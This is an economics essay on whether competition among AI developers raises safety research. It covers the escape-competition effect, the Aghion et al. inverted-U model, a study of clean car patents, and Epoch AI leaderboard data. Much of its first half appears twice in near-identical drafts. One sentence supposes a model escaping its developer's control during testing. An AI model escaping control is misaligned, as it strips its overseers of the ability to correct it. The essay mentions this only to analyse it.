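# Does competition push AI developers to invest in safety research as it pushes them to invest in capabilities?

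## The escape-competition effect and what it assumes

The escape-competition effect is an idea from the economics of innovation. Firms that compete hard for the same customers earn thin profits, so they can have more to gain than more profitable firms from an invention that puts them ahead of their rivals. Companies that build AI systems compete hard in this way, and they spend heavily on making those systems more capable. They also spend on safety research, which aims to keep the systems from behaving in unintended or harmful ways. Even if competition spurs capability research, whether it also spurs safety research depends on an assumption in the economic model.

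### Two bakeries

Suppose there are two bakeries on the same street, and each owner will close unless she makes £40,000 a year, roughly what she could earn elsewhere (all figures here are illustrative). Economists call any profit above that amount "rent", and a firm usually earns it by having something its rivals lack. Rivalry is how hard the two owners compete for the same buyers. If they have a quiet understanding not to undercut each other, rivalry is weak and each earns £10,000 in rent. If that understanding collapses into a price war, each earns £2,000 in rent.

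Now one of them considers buying a better oven. A clearly better loaf would win her most of the street's trade, so her post-innovation rent would be £20,000 whether the two had been in a truce or a price war. Her pre-innovation rent, what she earns if she doesn't buy the oven or it doesn't work, is £10,000 in the truce and £2,000 in the price war. The oven is therefore worth £10,000 a year to her in the truce and £18,000 in the price war. If it costs £14,000 a year, she buys it only in the price war. This is the escape-competition effect, in which rivalry cuts pre-innovation rent more than post-innovation rent and so increases the gain from innovating.

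Now suppose a baker has fallen behind. The shop opposite already has the better oven, and she earns no rent. Buying the same oven would only bring her level, which is worth £10,000 a year under a truce and £2,000 in a price war. Competition therefore reduces her reward for catching up, which economists call the Schumpeterian effect.

The ovens also send smoke into the flats behind the shops, and a filter on the chimney would stop it. The people who live there own no bakery and may never buy the bread, so the smoke is an external harm, meaning harm to people who are neither the firm nor its customers.

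### Schumpeter against Arrow

Economists argued for decades about whether rivalry encourages or discourages invention before anyone built a model in which it could do both. In their survey of the field, *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) trace the modern debate to Joseph Schumpeter, writing in 1943. Research costs money up front, and a firm recovers it only if the invention earns a rent for a while. If rivals copy the invention at once and push the price down to the cost of making one more unit, the inventor recovers nothing and has no reason to invent. Governments grant patents largely to prevent this. On this view, a market can easily have too much competition.

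Kenneth Arrow reached the opposite conclusion in 1962. If a monopolist and a firm in a fiercely competitive market would each hold a monopoly after inventing, their rents after the invention would be equal. But the monopolist already earns a rent, and much of what the invention brings in only replaces it, so the competitive firm has more to gain. This is Arrow's replacement effect. Shapiro's chapter *Competition and Innovation* (2012) opens with a passage in which Arrow allows that monopoly might do better in one respect, because a monopolist may keep more of what an invention earns.

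Later theorists added complications. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist facing a would-be entrant has a strong reason to invent before the entrant does, since one monopoly earns more than two competing firms earn together. By the 1990s the standard models mostly predicted that competition discourages innovation, while the data on firms increasingly pointed the other way. Griffith and Van Reenen had themselves found, with Richard Blundell, that British industries which became more open to imports or less concentrated went on to produce more innovations. (Within an industry, though, firms with larger market shares innovated more. The evidence has never been tidy.)

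### The 2005 model

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) tried to fit all of this into one account in *Competition and Innovation*. Two of the five, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, later shared half of the 2025 Nobel economics prize for earlier work on how growth comes from new products displacing old ones (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, 2025).

Their model has many industries, each with two firms. A firm innovates one step at a time, and each step lowers its production costs. No firm can get more than one step ahead, because when a leader innovates again, the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology. So at any time, either the two firms in an industry are neck and neck, meaning their products are about equally good (in the model, equally cheap to make), or one leads by a step. A leader does no research, since it can't widen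 its lead.

In this model, rivalry is the degree to which two neck-and-neck firms fail to collude on price. A leader earns π₁, a laggard earns nothing, and a neck-and-neck firm earns (1 − Δ)π₁. Δ measures rivalry and runs from one half (the firms collude perfectly and split the leader's profit) to one (they compete all profit away). More rivalry therefore increases a neck-and-neck firm's gain from getting ahead, Δπ₁, and reduces a laggard's gain from catching up, (1 − Δ)π₁. The bakers' figures follow this pattern.

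Research is costly at an increasing rate: doubling the effort quadruples the cost. A laggard also gets some help from copying, at a rate h. Aghion and colleagues then solve for how much research each firm does when it ignores the difference between money now and money later. For a neck-and-neck firm the answer is

n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ₁) − h

and for a laggard it is

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁) − h − n₀

The first expression rises with Δ. The second falls because a higher Δ raises n₀, which in turn lowers n₋₁. A laggard has less reason to catch up when its rival will then try harder to pull away again.

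Total innovation depends on how many industries are in each state, which rivalry also changes. When rivalry is weak, neck-and-neck firms have little reason to innovate, so industries stay in that state for a long time. A little more rivalry then mostly affects firms that respond by innovating more. When rivalry is fierce, one of the neck-and-neck firms soon pulls ahead, and the laggard has little reason to catch up. Industries then spend most of their time with a leader and a laggard, and still more rivalry discourages the laggard, the only firm doing research. Total innovation can therefore follow an inverted U, rising with rivalry to a peak and then falling.

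The table uses illustrative values and assumes that a leader's profit is a quarter of industry sales and the copying rate is 0.25. The research and innovation columns show rates of success per unit of time.

| Rivalry (Δ) | Research by each neck-and-neck firm | Research by a laggard | Share of time neck and neck | Total innovation in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (full collusion) | 0.31 | 0.25 | 45% | 0.554 |
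| 0.81 (the peak) | 0.43 | 0.18 | 33% | 0.577 |
| 1.00 (no collusion) | 0.50 | 0.15 | 29% | 0.573 |

As competition rises across the range, neck-and-neck firms increase their research by more than half and laggards cut theirs by two fifths, yet the total barely changes past the peak. A nearly flat total can therefore hide large, opposite responses. The model does not always produce an inverted U. Aghion and colleagues prove that innovation rises with competition throughout the range if copying is easy enough relative to the leader's profit, and falls throughout if copying is hard enough.

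### The British evidence

To test the model, Aghion and colleagues used data on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by the firms' US patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition as one minus the average price-cost margin, which is roughly profit (after the cost of capital) as a share of sales. A value of 1 means firms make no margin, and 0.95 means an average margin of 5%. Averaging by industry and year gave 354 data points.

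The fitted curve was an inverted U that peaked near 0.95, which was also the median, so there were industries on both sides of the peak. Controlling for lasting differences between industries made the curve sharper.

Causation could run the other way, since a firm that invents a lot may drive out its competitors. Aghion and colleagues dealt with this by using policy changes that affected competition for reasons unconnected with patents: the Thatcher government's privatisations (steel and telecoms among them), the European Single Market programme of 1988, and interventions by Britain's Monopolies and Mergers Commission in industries such as brewing. The estimates hardly changed. The data also fitted two further predictions, that technology gaps between firms would be wider where competition was stronger and that the inverted U would be steeper in industries whose firms were closer to neck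 and neck.

Some of the checks were weaker. Using research spending in place of patents gave the same shape, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant. Fitted separately, the four most innovative industries each showed "part or all" of an inverted U, a loose description that could include a curve that only rises.

### Does the curve hold up?

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, reanalyzed the same data. He objected that the original method fits a quadratic, and a quadratic that rises and then bends must eventually fall, even if innovation really just levels off. So in *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation*, Gelman (2025) fitted a more flexible curve, two straight lines joined by a smooth bend, which could level off instead. This curve also fell after rising. In *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*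 (2025), a short write-up for the *Journal of Robustness Reports*, he puts the probability of a rise followed by a fall at over 99%.

He still doesn't believe the larger claim. The result appears only if every industry has a curve of the same shape, and the data are too sparse to estimate a separate curve for each. Few points lie at the high-rivalry end, so the falling half of the curve depends on patent counts in a couple of industries. The sample consists of firms with names from A to L plus the large research spenders. He doubts that changes in an industry's patent count over time track changes in its innovation. He also complains that the main analysis allows no delay between rivalry and patents, though Aghion and colleagues had partly answered this by repeating the analysis on five-year averages and finding the same shape.

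Juan Correa (2010), in *Innovation and Competition in a Memory Process*, found a different problem in the same data, a break in 1983. Shortly before, the United States had set up a new appeals court for patents, which by some accounts made patents easier to get and lowered their quality. The British firms were patenting in America, so this could have changed what a patent count measures. Correa (2012), in *Innovation and competition*, reports that the inverted U disappears once he allows for the break. More competition went with more innovation up to 1982, and after that there was no relationship.

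Results from other countries are mixed. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative link between competition and patents among listed American manufacturers. Correa and Ornaghi, in *Competition and Innovation*, also studied American manufacturing and found faster technical advance in more competitive markets. The survey by Griffith and Van Reenen lists support for the inverted U from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France, and results that cast doubt on it from Sweden and Japan. A Spanish study found a positive link and attributed it to the threat of bankruptcy, which the 2005 model leaves out. Under that threat, a lagging firm has to innovate to survive. Case studies also disagree. Innovation rose after the American government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T, but a study of prosecuted American cartels found more innovation while the cartels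 were running, perhaps because the firms had more cash.

Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has "held up reasonably well" and that the link between competition and innovation is, on average, more often positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper, so she is not a neutral judge of the curve. The spread of results fits their second conclusion better than their first. I trust the rising part of the curve more than the falling part, but I don't trust either enough to say where a particular industry sits on it.

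## The escape-competition effect and what it assumes

The escape-competition effect is an idea from the economics of innovation. Firms that compete hard for the same customers earn thin profits, and they can have more to gain from an invention than a firm with comfortable profits, because the invention puts them ahead of their rivals. AI developers compete for the same customers and spend heavily on making their systems more capable. They also spend on safety research, which aims to keep those systems from behaving in unintended or harmful ways. If competition spurs the capability research, it may also spur the safety research, but that depends on an assumption in the economic model.

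### Two bakeries

Suppose two bakeries face each other across a street (all figures here are illustrative). Each owner will close unless she clears £40,000 a year, roughly what she could earn elsewhere. Any profit beyond what a firm needs to stay in business is called economic rent. A firm usually earns rent because it has something its rivals lack. Rivalry is how hard the two owners compete for the same buyers. If they have a quiet understanding not to undercut each other, rivalry is weak and each earns £10,000 in rent. If that understanding breaks down and they start a price war, each earns £2,000 in rent.

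Now one of them considers buying a better oven. A clearly better loaf would win her most of the street's trade and a post-innovation rent of £20,000 a year, whether the two had been in a truce or a price war. Her pre-innovation rent, which she earns if she doesn't buy the oven or it doesn't work, is £10,000 in the truce and £2,000 in the price war. The oven is therefore worth an extra £10,000 a year to her in the truce and £18,000 in the war. If it costs £14,000 a year, she buys it only in the war. In this escape-competition effect, rivalry increases the gain from innovating because it cuts pre-innovation rent more than post-innovation rent.

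For a baker who has fallen behind, however, competition shrinks the reward for catching up, which economists call the Schumpeterian effect. Suppose the shop opposite already has the better oven and she earns no rent. Buying the same oven would only bring her level, which is worth £10,000 a year under a truce and £2,000 in a price war.

The bakeries' ovens also send smoke into the flats behind the shops, whose residents own no bakery and may never buy the bread. This is external harm, meaning harm to people who are neither the firm nor its customers. A filter on the chimney would stop it.

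### Schumpeter against Arrow

Economists argued for decades about whether competition encourages or discourages invention before anyone put both effects into one model. In their survey of the field, *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, Griffith and Van Reenen (2021) draw the case against competition from Joseph Schumpeter, writing in 1943. Research costs money up front, and a firm recovers that money only if it can, for a while, charge more than the cost of making one more unit. If rivals copy the invention at once and push the price down to that cost, the firm recovers nothing and has no reason to invent. Governments grant patents for much the same reason. On this view, a market can easily have too much competition.

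Kenneth Arrow reached the opposite conclusion in 1962 by considering what a firm already earns before it invents. If a monopolist and a firm in a fiercely competitive market would each hold a monopoly after inventing, their post-innovation rents are equal. But the monopolist already earns a rent, and much of what the invention brings in merely replaces it, so the competitive firm has more to gain. This is Arrow's replacement effect. Arrow did allow that monopoly might do better in one respect, because a monopolist may keep more of what an invention earns (quoted in Shapiro 2012, *Competition and Innovation*).

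Later theorists added complications. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed in 1982 that a monopolist facing a would-be entrant has a strong reason to invent before the entrant does, since one monopoly earns more than two competing firms earn together. By the 1990s the standard models mostly predicted that competition discourages innovation, while the data on firms increasingly pointed the other way. Griffith and Van Reenen had themselves found, with Richard Blundell, that British industries which became more open to imports or less concentrated went on to produce more innovations. (Within an industry, though, firms with larger market shares innovated more.)

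### The 2005 model

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, tried to explain all of this with one theory. Two of the five researchers, Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, shared half of the 2025 Nobel economics prize for their theory of growth through creative destruction, in which new products displace old ones (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2025*, 2025).

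Their model has many industries, each with two firms. A firm innovates one step at a time, and each step lowers its production costs. Neither firm can get more than one step ahead, because when a leader innovates again, the follower automatically learns the leader's previous technology. The two firms are therefore either neck and neck, meaning their products are about equally good (in the model, equally cheap to make), or one is a step ahead. A leader does no research, since it can't widen its lead.

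In this model, rivalry is the extent to which two neck-and-neck firms fail to collude on price. A leader earns π₁, a laggard earns nothing, and a neck-and-neck firm earns (1 − Δ)π₁, where Δ measures rivalry and runs from one half (the firms collude perfectly and split the leader's profit) to one (they compete all profit away). Getting ahead therefore raises a neck-and-neck firm's profit by Δπ₁, which grows with rivalry, while catching up raises a laggard's profit by (1 − Δ)π₁, which shrinks with rivalry. The bakers' figures follow this pattern.

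Research gets dearer the more of it a firm does: doubling the effort quadruples the cost. A laggard also gets some help from copying, at a rate h. Aghion and colleagues then solve for how much research each firm does, taking the simple case in which firms value later profit as much as present profit. For a neck-and-neck firm the answer is

n₀ = √(h² + 2Δπ₁) − h

and for a laggard it is

n₋₁ = √(h² + n₀² + 2π₁) − h − n₀

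Research by neck-and-neck firms rises with Δ. Research by laggards falls, because Δ raises n₀ and a higher n₀ drags n₋₁ down.

Total innovation depends on how many industries are neck-and-neck and how many have a leader and a laggard, and rivalry changes that mix. When rivalry is weak, neck-and-neck firms have little reason to innovate, so industries stay neck-and-neck for longer. A bit more rivalry then mostly affects firms that respond by innovating more. When rivalry is fierce, one neck-and-neck firm soon pulls ahead, and the laggard has little reason to catch up. Industries then spend most of their time with a leader and a laggard, and still more rivalry discourages the laggard, which is the only firm doing research. Total innovation can therefore rise with rivalry, peak and then fall, forming an inverted U.

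The table uses illustrative values, with a leader's profit at a quarter of industry sales and a copying rate of 0.25. The research and innovation columns show rates of success per unit of time.

| Rivalry (Δ) | Research by each neck-and-neck firm | Research by a laggard | Share of time neck and neck | Total innovation in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (full collusion) | 0.31 | 0.25 | 45% | 0.554 |
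| 0.81 (the peak) | 0.43 | 0.18 | 33% | 0.577 |
| 1.00 (no collusion) | 0.50 | 0.15 | 29% | 0.573 |

Across the range of rivalry, neck-and-neck firms raise their research by more than half and laggards cut theirs by two fifths, yet the total barely changes after the peak. The model produces an inverted U only under some conditions. Aghion and colleagues prove that innovation rises with rivalry throughout if copying is easy enough relative to the leader's profit, and falls throughout if copying is hard enough.

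### The British evidence

Aghion and colleagues tested the model on 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange, in 17 industries, from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by the firms' US patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured rivalry as one minus the average price-cost margin, which is roughly profit (after the cost of capital) as a share of sales. A value of 1 means no margin, and 0.95 means a margin of 5%. Averaging by industry and year gave 354 data points.

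The fitted curve was an inverted U that peaked near the median of 0.95, so there were industries on both sides of the peak.

Causation could run backwards, since a firm that invents a lot may drive out its competitors and so reduce rivalry. To address this, Aghion and colleagues used policy changes that altered rivalry for reasons largely unrelated to patents. These were the Thatcher government's privatisations (steel and telecoms among them), the European Single Market programme of 1988, and interventions by Britain's Monopolies and Mergers Commission in industries such as brewing. The estimates hardly changed. The data also fitted two further predictions, that technology gaps between firms would be wider where rivalry was stronger and that the inverted U would be steeper in industries whose firms were closer in technology.

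Some of the checks were weaker. Using research spending instead of patents gave the same shape, but the sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant. When fitted separately, the four most innovative industries each showed "part or all" of an inverted U, a phrase that could describe a curve that only rises.

### Does the curve hold up?

Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, reanalyzed the same data. He objected that the original method more or less forces the curve to come down, because a quadratic that bends must eventually fall even if innovation really just levels off. In *Reanalysis of that Nobel prizewinning study of patents and innovation* (2025), he fitted a more flexible curve, two straight lines with a smooth bend between them, that could level off, but it still came down. In a short write-up for the *Journal of Robustness Reports*, *Reconsidering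 of "Competition and Innovation"* (2025), he puts the probability of a rise followed by a fall at over 99%.

He still doesn't accept the larger claim. The result appears only if the analysis assumes that every industry's curve has the same shape, and the data are too sparse to estimate a separate curve for each. Few points lie at the high-rivalry end, so the falling half of the curve depends on patent counts in a couple of industries. The sample consists of firms with names from A to L plus the large research spenders. He doubts that changes in an industry's patent count over time track changes in its innovation. He also objects that the analysis allows no delay between rivalry and patents, though Aghion and colleagues had partly addressed this by repeating the analysis on five-year averages and finding the same shape.

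In *Innovation and Competition in a Memory Process* (2010), Juan Correa found a different problem in the same data: a break in 1983, shortly after the United States set up a new appeals court for patents. Adam Jaffe and Josh Lerner have argued that the court made patents easier to get and lowered their quality. Since the British firms were patenting in America, this could have changed what a patent count means. In *Innovation and competition* (2012), Correa reports that the inverted U disappears once he allows for the break. He finds that more competition went with more innovation up to 1982, but finds no relationship after that.

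Results from elsewhere are mixed. Hashmi (2013), in *Competition and Innovation*, found a mildly negative link between competition and patents among listed American manufacturers. Correa and Ornaghi, in *Competition and Innovation*, also studied American manufacturing and found faster technical advance in more competitive markets. Griffith and Van Reenen's survey lists support for the inverted U from South Africa, Switzerland, the Netherlands and France, and results that cast doubt on it from Sweden and Japan. Beneito, Rochina-Barrachina and Sanchis found a positive link in Spanish data. They attribute this to the threat of bankruptcy, which gives laggards a reason to innovate that the 2005 model leaves out. Evidence from antitrust cases is also mixed. Watzinger and colleagues found that innovation rose after the American government broke up AT&T's telephone monopoly, but Kang, looking at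 prosecuted American cartels, found more innovation while the cartels were running, perhaps because the firms had more cash.

Griffith and Van Reenen conclude that the inverted U has "held up reasonably well" and that the link between competition and innovation tends, on average, to be more positive than negative. Griffith co-wrote the 2005 paper, so she is not a neutral judge of the curve. The claim of a mostly positive link seems safer than the claim of an inverted U. The rising part of the curve deserves more trust than the falling part, but neither is reliable enough to establish where a particular industry sits.

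### Whose profit goes up?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns inventions that firms expected to profit from, since firms patent what they hope will make money. In the 2005 model, likewise, an innovation cuts the innovator's own costs, and the innovator keeps the whole saving until its rival catches up. The model therefore assumes that success raises the innovator's profit. The escape-competition effect depends on this assumption, because rivalry can only enlarge a gain that already exists.

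Suppose the chimney filter costs £3,000 a year. The bread tastes the same, so the baker who fits it earns £3,000 less, whether the bakers are in a truce or a price war. The filter therefore doesn't help her escape competition. The calculation changes if buyers care about the smoke, a case economists have modelled separately, or if somebody makes her pay for the smoke.

AI safety work ranges from fixes that paying customers notice to protections that benefit only third parties, so no single answer covers all of it. It is more useful to ask of each project whether more competition would raise or lower a developer's spending on it.

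## How rivalry changes the payoff when buyers value safety

Some customers might mind the smoke enough to pay more for a loaf from the bakery with the filter. The filter would then bring in money as well as cost it, and a baker could use it to get ahead of her rival. Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023) model this case for cars in *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*. Their measure of rivalry comes from the 2005 paper, which Aghion also led.

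### A model of cleaner cars

Two firms sell cars that are equally good, equally clean and equally expensive to build. In each period one of them, picked by chance, has an idea for a cleaner car and decides how much to spend on developing it. If the project succeeds, its cars emit 1/γ as much as its rival's for the rest of that period (half as much if γ = 2). Both firms then get the new technology for free and start the next period equal.

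How much the cleaner car earns depends on the buyers. Buyers in the model pay for cleanliness only because they feel guilty or embarrassed about their own emissions, since one person's choice of car makes no noticeable difference to the air she breathes. The parameter δ measures how strongly they feel this. A car that is γ times cleaner is worth γ^δ times as much to a buyer. If γ = 2, buyers will pay about 25% more for the cleaner car when δ = 0.32 and nothing extra when δ = 0.

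Suppose each car costs £20,000 to build (an illustrative figure). The rival can't sell for less than that without losing money, so the firm with the cleaner car can charge up to £25,000 before buyers switch. It takes the whole market and keeps £5,000 of every £25,000, or a fifth of sales. As a share of the industry's sales, the leader's profit is

π₁ = 1 − γ^(−δ)

and this is its post-innovation rent.

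If the project fails, the two firms are still neck and neck, and their profits depend on the intensity of rivalry, Δ, which again runs from one half (full collusion) to one (a price war). Under full collusion, both charge £25,000 and split the leader's profit. They can't charge more because outside firms can copy the previous generation of car and would undercut them. In a price war, both charge £20,000 and earn nothing. In general, each earns a pre-innovation rent of (1 − Δ)π₁, so success is worth an extra Δπ₁.

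A chance z of success costs κz²/2, where κ sets how expensive research is. The firm picks the z that maximises its expected profit:

zπ₁ + (1 − z)(1 − Δ)π₁ − κz²/2

Each small increase in z brings in Δπ₁ for every unit of extra probability and costs κz. The firm stops where the two are equal, which gives

z = (Δ/κ)(1 − γ^(−δ))

The formula applies when κ is larger than π₁, so that research is too expensive for the firm to make success certain.

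### Rivalry multiplies what buyers will pay

The table applies the formula with κ = 0.5, which means guaranteed success would cost a quarter of the industry's sales. All values are illustrative.

| Extra that buyers will pay for the cleaner car | Leader's profit (share of sales) | Effort z at Δ = 0.50 | Effort z at Δ = 0.75 | Effort z at Δ = 1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
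| 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Going from full collusion to a price war doubles research effort in both of the first two rows, but that adds a good deal of research when effort starts at 0.20 and almost none when it starts at 0.02. The formula multiplies rivalry and buyers' concern together, so each has more effect when the other is strong. Economists call such forces complements. Buyers' concern determines how much a firm can earn from a cleaner car, and rivalry determines how much of that the firm would have earned without one.

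When buyers don't care about safety, γ^δ is 1 and the leader can't charge more than its rival. The formula then gives zero effort at every level of rivalry, as it would for a chimney filter that no customer cares about. This result doesn't depend on the model's simplifications. Suppose a car maker also earns rent from a famous badge. A price war may shrink that rent, but by the same amount whether or not the firm has developed a cleaner engine, so the engine still adds nothing to its profit.

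The same formula can be applied separately to each of a firm's two kinds of project. Suppose buyers would pay 25% more for a step in capability and 2% more for a step in safety. Rivalry would double both efforts, from 0.20 to 0.40 for capability and from 0.02 to 0.04 for safety. Safety research would rise, but the gap between them would also double, from 0.18 to 0.36. Aghion and colleagues make a related point about cars. In a fuller model, they write, competition would generally encourage dirty inventions such as SUVs as well as clean ones, and the clean share would depend on how much buyers cared.

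More clean research doesn't guarantee less pollution either, because competition also lowers prices, so people buy more cars and emit more. In the 25% case with γ = 2, emissions under full collusion are 0.72 of what they would be if the industry sold only the old model at cost. In a price war they are 0.76 of that level, even though firms do twice as much clean research. If research costs half as much (κ = 0.25), moving from collusion to a price war instead lowers emissions from 0.64 to 0.52, because enough projects succeed to outweigh the extra driving. The paper proves that, in general, more rivalry reduces pollution when research is cheap enough and increases it when research is expensive.

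In the same way, rivalry among AI developers could make each use of a model safer but lower prices so much that increased use raises total harm.

### A developer that has fallen behind

The car model leaves out firms that have fallen behind. Both makers start every period with the best existing technology, so neither ever has to do research just to catch up. In the model, rivalry therefore always encourages clean research when buyers care about clean technology.

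In the 2005 model of Aghion and colleagues, catching up is worth (1 − Δ)π₁ to a laggard. Putting that reward into the car model for a single period gives an effort of

z = ((1 − Δ)/κ)(1 − γ^(−δ))

With the 25% step and κ = 0.5, a laggard's effort is 0.20 under full collusion, 0.10 at Δ = 0.75 and zero in a price war. Buyers want the cleaner car equally in all three cases. But when the laggard has one to sell, its rival does too, and in a price war neither can charge extra for it. Rivalry can therefore reduce even safety work that buyers value.

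In this one-period version, the combined research effort of one neck-and-neck firm and one laggard is 0.40 at every level of rivalry. More rivalry only moves research from the laggard to the neck-and-neck firm. But the laggard's drop to zero is exaggerated, because a real laggard looks more than one period ahead, and catching up gives it the chance to pull in front later. The 2005 model includes that chance, so its laggards cut their research as rivalry grows but never stop.

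A firm can also be behind on something other than safety. Suppose buyers value a rival's AI model 40% more than the firm's, and the firm adds a safety feature that raises its model's value to them by 25%. If every buyer picks the best value, the firm still sells nothing, so the feature earns it nothing. But real buyers have different needs, so some will choose a weaker model because it runs on their own computers or handles their language better, and they may pay for a safety feature on it too.

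### Do car makers behave this way?

Aghion and colleagues tested the prediction on 7,060 firms in the car industry by measuring how far each firm's patenting shifted from dirty to clean technology between 1998–2002 and 2008–2012. Clean patents covered electric or hydrogen propulsion or related technology such as batteries, and dirty patents covered the internal-combustion engine. Among firms that patented at all, the average firm went from 0.78 clean and 4.3 dirty inventions in the early period to 3.2 of each in the later one.

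They measured buyers' concern with two international surveys, the International Social Survey Programme and the World Values Survey. Both asked people whether they would accept higher taxes to protect the environment. One also asked about paying higher prices, and the other about giving up part of one's income. Averaging the answers gave each of 25 countries one score for around 2000 and another for around 2010. Each firm's exposure to concern was an average of these scores, weighted towards the countries where it had filed more of its patents in earlier decades.

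Competition was harder to measure because a successful patent gives its owner market power. So the researchers estimated how competitive each firm's markets were from the mark-ups (price relative to cost) of other firms, excluding close competitors in the same narrow industry. Their main analysis also controlled for fuel prices, environmental regulation, income, population, industry and the firm's home country.

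At an average level of competition, clean patents grew about 16% more than dirty ones where concern rose by one standard deviation, with a plausible range of roughly 11% to 22% based on the standard error. Where competition was one standard deviation above average, the figure was about 20%. This four-point increase is the estimate most directly relevant to rivalry, and its plausible range is one to seven points. Competition by itself had an estimated effect of about 1%, with a range from −7% to 9%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

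This result for rivalry's own effect is weaker than the model's prediction that competition raises clean research whenever buyers care at all. The researchers reply that the model also predicts a tiny direct effect if concern is small. That is true, but it makes the prediction hard to disprove.

About two thirds of the extra four points come from firms filing fewer dirty patents. The increase in clean patents is small and not statistically significant. In this sample, competition seems to have helped concerned buyers steer firms away from dirty engines more than it led firms to invent clean ones. For AI, the equivalent would be rivalry discouraging work that alarms customers, with much less evidence that it increases safety research.

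### The 17% rise in fuel prices

A realistic rise in both concern and competition would increase clean innovation as much as a 17% rise in fuel prices worldwide, according to the paper's simulation. The simulation increases each by the average change observed between the two periods, 0.78 of a standard deviation for concern and 0.08 for competition. Together these increases raise the clean share of patents by 5.4 percentage points.

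Greater concern at an average level of competition accounts for 13.75 of the 17 percentage points, and another 2.5 come from concern having a stronger effect in markets that are already competitive. The simulated increase in competition contributes about a quarter of a point. That increase was very small, so the simulation doesn't rule out a larger effect from a larger change. But anyone who cites the 17% as evidence that competition makes industries cleaner is mostly citing the effect of public opinion.

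Events over the decade also limit the claim. The clean share of patents rose by 35 points while environmental concern fell in most of the countries. By the paper's estimates, changes in concern and competition together lowered the clean share by about one point. Fuel prices, which doubled over the period, explain much of the rise, and tighter environmental policy explains nearly all of the rest.

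The study has other weaknesses. It covers only two periods, because the surveys asked the relevant questions only in those two. Opinion varies only between 25 countries, so there is much less independent variation than the sample size of 7,060 suggests. The researchers recalculated their standard errors with a method meant for this problem and got smaller ones, but they note that their setting goes somewhat beyond what the method formally covers. Only 2,662 of the firms patented in both periods. The study uses past patents as a proxy for sales, and willingness to pay tax as a proxy for willingness to pay for a car. Greener voters may also bring subsidies and regulations that the policy index misses.

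When the researchers analysed each firm separately in each country, which removes the need for the weights, concern alone no longer clearly shifted patenting towards clean technology, but concern combined with competition still did. In the abstract of an earlier draft, which covered 8,562 firms and 42 countries, Aghion and colleagues also report that concern mattered more where competition was stronger. The combined effect has persisted through several changes of method and deserves moderate confidence for cars, though its size is much less certain.

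### What carries over to AI

The formula holds for any feature that buyers will pay for, whatever their motive. A business that lets an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) work with its files has a selfish reason to pay for one that won't delete them. If it would pay 25% more, the top row of the table applies, and rivalry between neck-and-neck developers should increase research on preventing such deletions.

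Guilt matters only when the harm falls on somebody else, and the comparison with cars is weaker for such harms. A driver knows that she causes her own emissions, but a law firm that uses a chatbot to summarise contracts does nothing wrong when a stranger uses the same chatbot to plan a cyberattack. The firm's subscription helps pay for the model, but few people feel as guilty about a subscription as some do about driving. Some harms would involve no customer at all, for example if a model escaped its developer's control in testing before its release. For harms like these, δ may be close to zero, and surveys of AI buyers can only partly show how close.

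Embarrassment could have some of the effect on AI buyers that guilt has on car buyers. A hospital or government department might avoid a developer with a bad reputation even if its own use of the product was harmless. That would make δ positive, but its value would depend on scandals reaching the news.

### Are the frontier developers neck and neck?

Even for safety features that buyers want, the effect of rivalry depends on whether a developer is level with its competitors or behind them. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and tracks which model ranks highest. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. After Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, 17 models held the lead up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a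 year* described this as a sign that competition had become much fiercer.

But these are changes of model, and the new leader often comes from the company that already led. On the scores Epoch lists, every leading model from April to November 2025 was OpenAI's. The lead passed from one company to another only four times between December 2024 and June 2026, each time between OpenAI and Google. Counting changes of model therefore overstates how often developers overtake each other.

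The gaps between companies' scores are more informative than how often the lead changes, and they are often too small to mean anything. In Epoch's mid-2026 table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has 161.0, and each score is uncertain by several points. When Fable 5 came out, ProPakistani reported Epoch's figures in the opposite order, with 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. Epoch re-estimates old scores as new results come in, and it counts any increase, however small, as a change of leader.

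Later in 2026 three companies had similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, though Fable 5.1 led on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By late October Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Fable 5.1, while GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared the top spot (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, as reported in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI estimates that the index has recently risen about 14 points a year, so an eight-point gap would be roughly seven months of progress. That is a real lead if the scores are comparable, but Epoch has also changed the index's statistical method (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian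 model*). OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2.

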